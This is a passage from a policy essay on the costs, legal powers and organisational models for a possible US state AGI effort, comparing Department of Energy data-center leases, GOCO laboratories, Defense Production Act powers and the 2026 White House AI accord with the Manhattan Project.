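Companies submitted proposals before the deadline in December. But by August 26, 2026, the department was turning them down for the time being, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, said it would focus on finishing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason, and said the department had not ruled out large data centers there in the future.

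Several other explanations are possible, though the department mentioned none of them. The two parcels together are less than half the size of Brookfield's, and part of the land is in a national park. There is also local opposition, and the two counties around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, have adopted two-year bans on new data centers. Those bans would not have blocked the project by themselves, because they do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules.

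If Williams's explanation is complete, the department ran short of capacity to negotiate leases before it ran short of land or interested companies. The Army's office for K-25 managed an enormous contract with about 70 people, but it had wartime powers and could start work before settling the financial terms. At these sites, the department has to reach agreement with investors, utilities and regulators before construction starts.

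### The national laboratories' computers and the Genesis Mission

The department does have its own AI computers at the national laboratories, most of which are GOCO sites, as Hanford was. The University of Chicago still manages Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to its wartime Metallurgical Laboratory. A partnership of the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research organization, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratories' computers mostly serve scientists in government and universities.

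In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. The order directs the department to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data into a shared platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI to plan and run experiments. It covers science, energy and national security, and does not set AGI as a goal.

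Federal funding for the mission started small. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million, about a third of one percent of the sum promised for Paducah. It also announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The companies contribute models, chips and expertise. OpenAI, for example, has put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which Investing News Network describes as part of the mission.

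Companies are also helping to pay for new machines. In October 2025 the department and the chip maker AMD announced two computers for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux and Discovery, at a cost of about $1 billion in public and private money. An official said that under the deal the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. A day after the AMD announcement, Nvidia said it would work with Oracle and the department on Solstice, a computer at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about as many chips as two of the eight buildings at Abilene can hold.

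The department stopped pursuing private data centers at Oak Ridge while the laboratory next door was getting new computers. These computers are far smaller than the private data centers would have been, but the government has a direct claim on their computing time.

### Leases compared with GOCO laboratories

The leases and the laboratories both put computers on federal land, but they divide ownership and control very differently.

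| | Leased site, as planned at Paducah | GOCO laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the land | The government | The government |
| Who owns the buildings and computers | The developer, the power company and possibly the tenant | Usually the government |
| Who pays | Private investors, who expect to earn it back from customers | Mainly Congress, through the department's budget |
| Who employs the operators | The developer | The contractor |
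| Who decides what the computers do | The developer's customers | The department sets the program, and laboratory scientists plan the work within it |
| Who loses if nobody needs the site | The developer and its lenders | The government |

Machines like Lux and Solstice fall between the two columns, because companies pay part of the cost and receive part of the computing time. Sharing a machine may suit scientific research, which can be scheduled around other users. It would suit a state AGI effort less well if the effort needed all of a large computer for months, as a major training run can.

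The great advantage of leasing for the government is that private investors pay. A single campus like Paducah could cost more than 300 times what the department initially put into the Genesis Mission, and Congress does not have to approve any of the money. Investors also bear the loss if the chips become outdated or demand falls.

In exchange, the government gives up most of its control. At Hanford it owned the reactors and took all the plutonium. When the department and its partners announced Paducah, they didn't mention any compute reserved for the government. The department could still ask for a share of the compute, or for stricter security, before it signs the lease. Brookfield would probably want something in return, because such terms could make the campus harder to rent or finance.

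The arrangement would be harder to change once the lease is signed. OpenAI's agreement at Portsmouth runs for 20 years, and lenders are relying on it. If the government later wanted that capacity for its own program, it would have to buy out the companies, rent compute from them, or find legal authority to take it over, even though it owns some of the land.

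## Proposals for a state AGI effort: its size and its builders

Under the Department of Energy's leases, private companies decide what to build and what to run on it. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI generally want the government to direct the work, or at least pay for it. Few have worked out what that would cost or which companies would do the building.

### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

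Berg and Ho (2025) give the most explicit estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI. They imagined the US government starting the project, pooling the companies' compute and spending the same share of GDP as it had on earlier programs. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA took about 0.8%, or $244 billion, at the height of the Apollo program.

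*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both programs at about 0.4%. Berg and Ho's figure may differ because they used NASA's whole budget at its peak. An "Apollo-sized" AI project could therefore mean $100 billion a year or nearly $250 billion.

Berg and Ho calculated the largest training run that three years of spending at the higher rate could pay for. An operation in the table is one addition or multiplication.

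| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Put 80% of it into hardware | $586 billion |
| Buy 22 billion operations per second for each dollar in the first year, improving by 30% a year | 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
| Run all the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations at full speed |
| Assume the chips average 40% of full speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ operations |
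| Use less precise numbers, which doubles the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

Berg and Ho checked this against Nvidia's sales. They project that the United States would buy about $230 billion of AI hardware a year anyway, and would soon have chips equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The article's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is about 9,500 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times their estimate for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run at the time.

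The Apollo-sized budget is almost the same as what buyers in the United States were already going to spend, so much of the project's advantage would come from pooling everyone's chips for one use. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move it about a year ahead.

Some of their assumptions look generous. In Epoch AI's later breakdown of a typical data center, computing hardware makes up 68% of the cost, a share that would cut the run in the table to about 1.0 × 10²⁹ operations. More seriously, the calculation omits experiments. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final training runs in 2024. At that ratio, the experiments behind a 100-day run would occupy the same chips for 900 days. A government project could skip some of them by starting from what the companies already knew, but Berg and Ho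 warn that scaling experiments and trial runs take time.

Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks too low. They estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and concluded that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But they appear to have assumed that a chip working at 40% of full speed draws only 40% of its full power. Without that assumption, the same calculation gives 18.5 gigawatts. At Abilene, 824 megawatts of computing equipment will do the work of about 1.02 million H100s, so 27 million would need around 22 gigawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but OpenAI expects the 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth to take six years to build. Building a single site of the size they had in mind by the end of 2027 looks infeasible, even with emergency powers. The government could split the training run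 between several sites, an option Berg and Ho mention but did not analyze.

### Private companies already spend more

President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission called it comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's first investments in it came to about a quarter of one percent of the Manhattan Project's annual rate of spending in today's terms. Companies have provided the large sums instead.

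After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE put Alphabet's new range at $195 billion to $205 billion. The four companies planned to spend about as much in one year as Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would spend in three.

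These totals are worldwide, and they include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI's figure for investment in AI data centers and equipment is a closer match. That investment reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share and well above Apollo's on either estimate.

If the government spent another $122 billion a year on chips, it would compete with these companies for chips from the same factories. Part of the money would probably go to higher prices, an effect Berg and Ho say they left out. In 1942 the Army had to compete for copper and machinists, but it had no rival buyers for enrichment plants.

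Public money could add more where investors have little reason to pay. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that companies spend too little on protecting their models from foreign governments. They work at Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They want the government to pay for security, research on keeping AI systems under control, and oversight of the project.

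A state AGI project might need new data centers for security. Several teams told Harris and Harris that, based on preliminary findings, nobody could retrofit an existing data center to withstand the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. If so, a government could not do as Berg and Ho assume and simply pool the companies' chips where they are. It would have to build in remote places, as the Army did for the Manhattan Project.

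A state AGI project might also need new factories. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers, and that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to installation. They expect moving even the critical supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years.

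Much of this evidence is hard to check because the sources are mostly anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out many details, including how an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. But the general point doesn't depend on any one example. The more a government worries about espionage and sabotage, the less it can use what companies have already built, and the more it has to build on its own.

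### What the proposals say about builders

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea official backing in November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The measures it proposed were more conventional than that name suggests. Congress would authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their equipment its highest priority rating. Groves bought things in much the same way, but the commission did not propose that the government own the plants, as it had in the Manhattan Project.

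Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government project that June in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the government will not leave superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to a start-up. He imagines a joint venture between cloud companies, AI companies and the government rather than literal nationalization, with the companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The leading AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars.

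Aschenbrenner is more specific about researchers than about builders. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, and he ends by telling his friends he will see them in the desert, which recalls Los Alamos. He mentions a "trillion-dollar cluster" without saying who would build or own it. But he expects the project's leader to put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of chips, so by his own account industry would be most of the project.

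He notes that private companies make components for today's nuclear weapons, but the government never lets a company possess a finished one. An AGI made by a joint venture would start out inside companies, so he calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

Harris and Harris give the most detailed account of ownership. Officials in dozens of agencies convinced them that if one department oversees a national project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy. But most of the specialists they interviewed, including people in government, doubted that the government could run one well day to day. They would limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command, while the AI companies did the technical work.

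They also doubt that Congress would pay for everything. They noted in 2025 that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion that year, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part Congress sets each year. The four companies' plans for 2026 would be more than 40% of the same federal total. They propose keeping private investors and giving them a share of the profits from any model the project can safely sell.

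Chessen and Martell reject the Manhattan Project as a model. They think a secret military project would damage public trust and concentrate power, and might push China into a race that it could win by building power plants faster. They propose a public program under civilian leadership, like Apollo, that would fund energy, safety research, data, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. The government would spend more on these areas than on the leading companies' own work, so a large budget would not necessarily give it control of the most capable models.

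Chessen and Martell also regard AGI as a general-purpose technology rather than a single decisive weapon. The history of such technologies gives some reason to doubt that a state project is inevitable. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. They could treat AI the same way if a model needed much more work before it was militarily useful. If a finished model could plan and carry out attacks with little preparation, governments would need to guard the model itself, and the comparison with electricity would be much weaker.

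Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts the nuclear comparison in one respect, which is that it draws attention to how much power one person can hold, whether a president who can launch nuclear weapons or a chief executive who can release a model. But a released model does its harm later, when many people misuse it. A government that wanted Groves's kind of control would therefore have to decide who may use a model and on what terms, which is a much broader task than guarding plutonium.

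### What the Defense Production Act allows

Several of these plans rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. Its most frequently used power, which resembles the priority ratings Groves fought for, lets the government require a company to fill a federal order before any other.

The government's power under the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first is well established and extends to software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A state effort could use this power to get priority on chips, electrical transformers or an existing AI model. The Act would give it less control over the factories that make most advanced AI chips, because those are in Taiwan.

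On paper, the act lets the President go much further. He can require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for defense. But administrations have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it. The regulations also normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

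The government would therefore have a strong legal case for demanding early access to a model that Anthropic already sells, but a much weaker one for ordering the company to train a new model. Rozenshtein thinks a court might see such an order as a demand for a new product, which the act does not clearly cover. The order could also raise free speech questions if judges treat training decisions as editorial choices. An order to build an AGI would presumably face the same objections.

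Berg and Ho suggest the government could also use the act to requisition power plants near a data center. The powers Rozenshtein describes don't clearly include this. The word "facilities" might cover the output of a power plant, but the government would rely on the least tested part of the law to take electricity from other customers.

The act also lets the President use loans and purchase commitments to encourage production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* explains. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for this, about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

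The administration has spent Defense Production Act money on other things. By late October 2026, the Department of Energy had announced up to $592 million for coal-fired power plants, a coal export terminal, a gas pipeline and transmission lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Several of the recent projects were in places with close elections.

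To release the funds, Trump declared natural gas capacity, transformers and transmission lines essential to national defense. Data centers need all of these, so a state AGI effort could use the same declarations to support makers of power equipment, if Congress supplied more money.

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes an extension that lasted only from November 2025 to January 2026. Later extensions kept the act in force until September. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 3 extended defense production powers again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

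The stopgap runs out on December 11. The act probably expires then too, since a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) uses that date for neighboring programs. A House committee has approved a longer-term bill by 41 votes to 0. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the government hold more money for production and would set limits on buying shares in companies. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, a builder with a six-year plan cannot count on having the act's powers for even six months.

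### Four ways to organize the work

The proposals reduce to four arrangements, which a government could combine. Hanford, for example, had both a cost-plus contract and a government-owned plant.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the capital | Who supplies the know-how | Who controls the work | What the Defense Production Act allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus contracts with existing firms | The government, as work proceeds | The firms | The government sets the task, and the firms manage their own staff and sites | Priority for federal orders, and compelled contracts within untested limits |
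| Merger of firms under state direction | Investors and Congress | The merged firms | A board or department that the government leads | Cooperation between willing firms, but no clear power to order a merger |
| GOCO plants | Congress, including the cost of replacing chips | The operating contractor | The government, as owner | Priority for equipment, and loans or purchase commitments for suppliers |
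| State as customer and landlord | Investors and lenders | The firms | The firms, within the terms of leases and purchases | Priority access to products already on sale |

Cost-plus contracts would be the quickest to start, because the companies already have staff and computers. These contracts also suit work that nobody can price in advance, which includes most research on AGI. The government would have to decide which costs to repay, which would be hard when the same chips train a secret model one month and serve customers the next. It would also own less at the end than it did at Hanford, unless the contract gave it the equipment or the model.

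A merger would put scarce researchers and compute in one organization. It would also end the competition that gives the government a choice of suppliers and a way to compare their claims. Aschenbrenner expects companies to join more or less voluntarily. One section of the act would help them by protecting companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under agreements the government has approved. That section does not expire with the rest of the law. But handing over a company is a much bigger step than cooperating on supplies, and the shareholders of a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars would expect compensation.

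In Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, the student Benson Pham proposes a looser version, a consortium with a private majority on its board. His main model is SEMATECH, a research partnership that 14 American chip companies formed in the 1980s. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the companies paid the other half and set the research program. Pham's consortium would coordinate power and shared research while the companies kept competing. It could not develop AGI products of its own, so it would be a form of industrial support rather than a state AGI effort.

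Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants would give the government the most control. It could build to its own security standard, decide what to run, and replace a contractor that left, as it replaced DuPont, but it would have to pay for everything. Harris and Harris mention a version in which the department sponsors a group of federally funded research centers to oversee the project.

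The government risks the least money and has the least say as a customer and landlord, the role it has had at Portsmouth and Paducah and in its purchases of commercial models. It can still try to use the terms of sale to control what it may do with those models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to ensure within 180 days that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The order soon led to a dispute with Anthropic that tested the government's power as a customer.

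### Would industrial firms build it?

The Manhattan Project's spending suggests that if production takes most of the money in a state AGI project, industrial firms will build it. This is fairly accurate about who would receive the money, since nearly all the cost of a data center goes to equipment makers, builders and power suppliers.

But whoever receives the money doesn't necessarily lead the work. The plutonium plant's scientists worked at universities and its builders worked at DuPont, and Groves put DuPont in charge.

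AI companies already employ both the researchers who design the model and the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working together during a training run. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns its data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, but they know how to specify what they need. A government would not have to bring scientists and industry together as Groves did, because these companies already have.

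The expensive parts also differ in whether they already exist. When Kellex took on K-25, the barrier the plant depended on did not exist, so the Army needed partners who could invent it. AI chips are extremely hard to make, but a government can buy them without knowing how to manufacture them. It would probably hire an AI company or a hyperscaler as its main contractor, with Nvidia, the builders and the power companies as suppliers.

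Industrial firms would have a stronger claim to lead if the government required a supply chain free of foreign parts. Designing new server controllers and making electrical transformers in the United States are manufacturing problems, and an AI company has no special skill in either. A state effort could then consist of two large programs, one run by AI researchers and one by manufacturers.

Customers change the bargain between the state and its contractor even more than skills do. DuPont had no commercial customers for plutonium. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of that compute. This is an average, and Anthropic had other costs to cover. Still, a contract that only repaid the cost of its chips would be a bad deal for a company that already lacks enough compute to meet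 demand.

The Anthropic dispute shows some of this in practice. The company's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday or face an order under the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued the company at $380 billion and warned of a massive legal fight.

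By Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat, according to Lawfare. It moved instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its services. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. Anthropic vowed to challenge any such designation in court. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that its product is essential to national defense.

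Losing the government as a customer did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth. The company took in slightly more in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. By contrast, a plutonium producer that lost the government's business in 1942 would have had no other customers.

The government also had some leverage. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Groves, by contrast, had told DuPont that no other company could build the plutonium plant, so he could not have threatened to go elsewhere. A government can threaten to switch suppliers if any capable model will do, but it may have only one supplier if it needs the very best model. A merger would deliberately leave it with only one.

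Easy copying also affects the bargain between the government and companies. Hanford had to keep making plutonium, so the government needed an operator year after year. If an AI company handed over a finished model, the government could run it indefinitely on its own computers. Companies can foresee this, so they would want payment in advance, a continuing role in improving the model, or limits on use like those at issue in Anthropic's dispute.

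The balance could shift quickly toward the government. AI companies need permits, electricity, protection from foreign spies and continued access to credit, and the government can help with all of them. If lenders withdrew from the whole industry, as some did from Oracle's projects, a federal contract might be the only way to finish a half-built campus. A company in that position would accept terms it would have refused in 2026. A war might have the same effect, because companies might feel the sense of duty that brought DuPont into the Manhattan Project, and courts tend to defer more to presidents in wartime.

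### After the White House accord

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration left AI development to companies. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

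These commitments in the accord do not mention public money or shared facilities. Each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", though laws or regulations may later "make sense", according to the partial text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Harris and Harris had wanted the government itself to monitor and pay for both security and control.

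An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. It also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by November 28. A legal definition could eventually matter to a state effort because Congress would need one to decide which companies and models a program covered.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The Greek technology site Infocom lists its four leaders:

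- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump was also expected to make the White House's AI coordinator
- Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office

The announcement gave the group no budget, no sites and no stated power over the companies, although its name suggests something like the Manhattan Engineer District. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and religious and public interest groups. None of the four officials runs the Department of Energy, which owns the federal sites and which Harris and Harris considered most likely to oversee a national project.

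Clayton compared the group's work to the way banks developed risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, where private firms own the business and the state supervises it. He said the group would also review existing law and discuss possible action by Congress, which would have to approve the money for the larger proposals.
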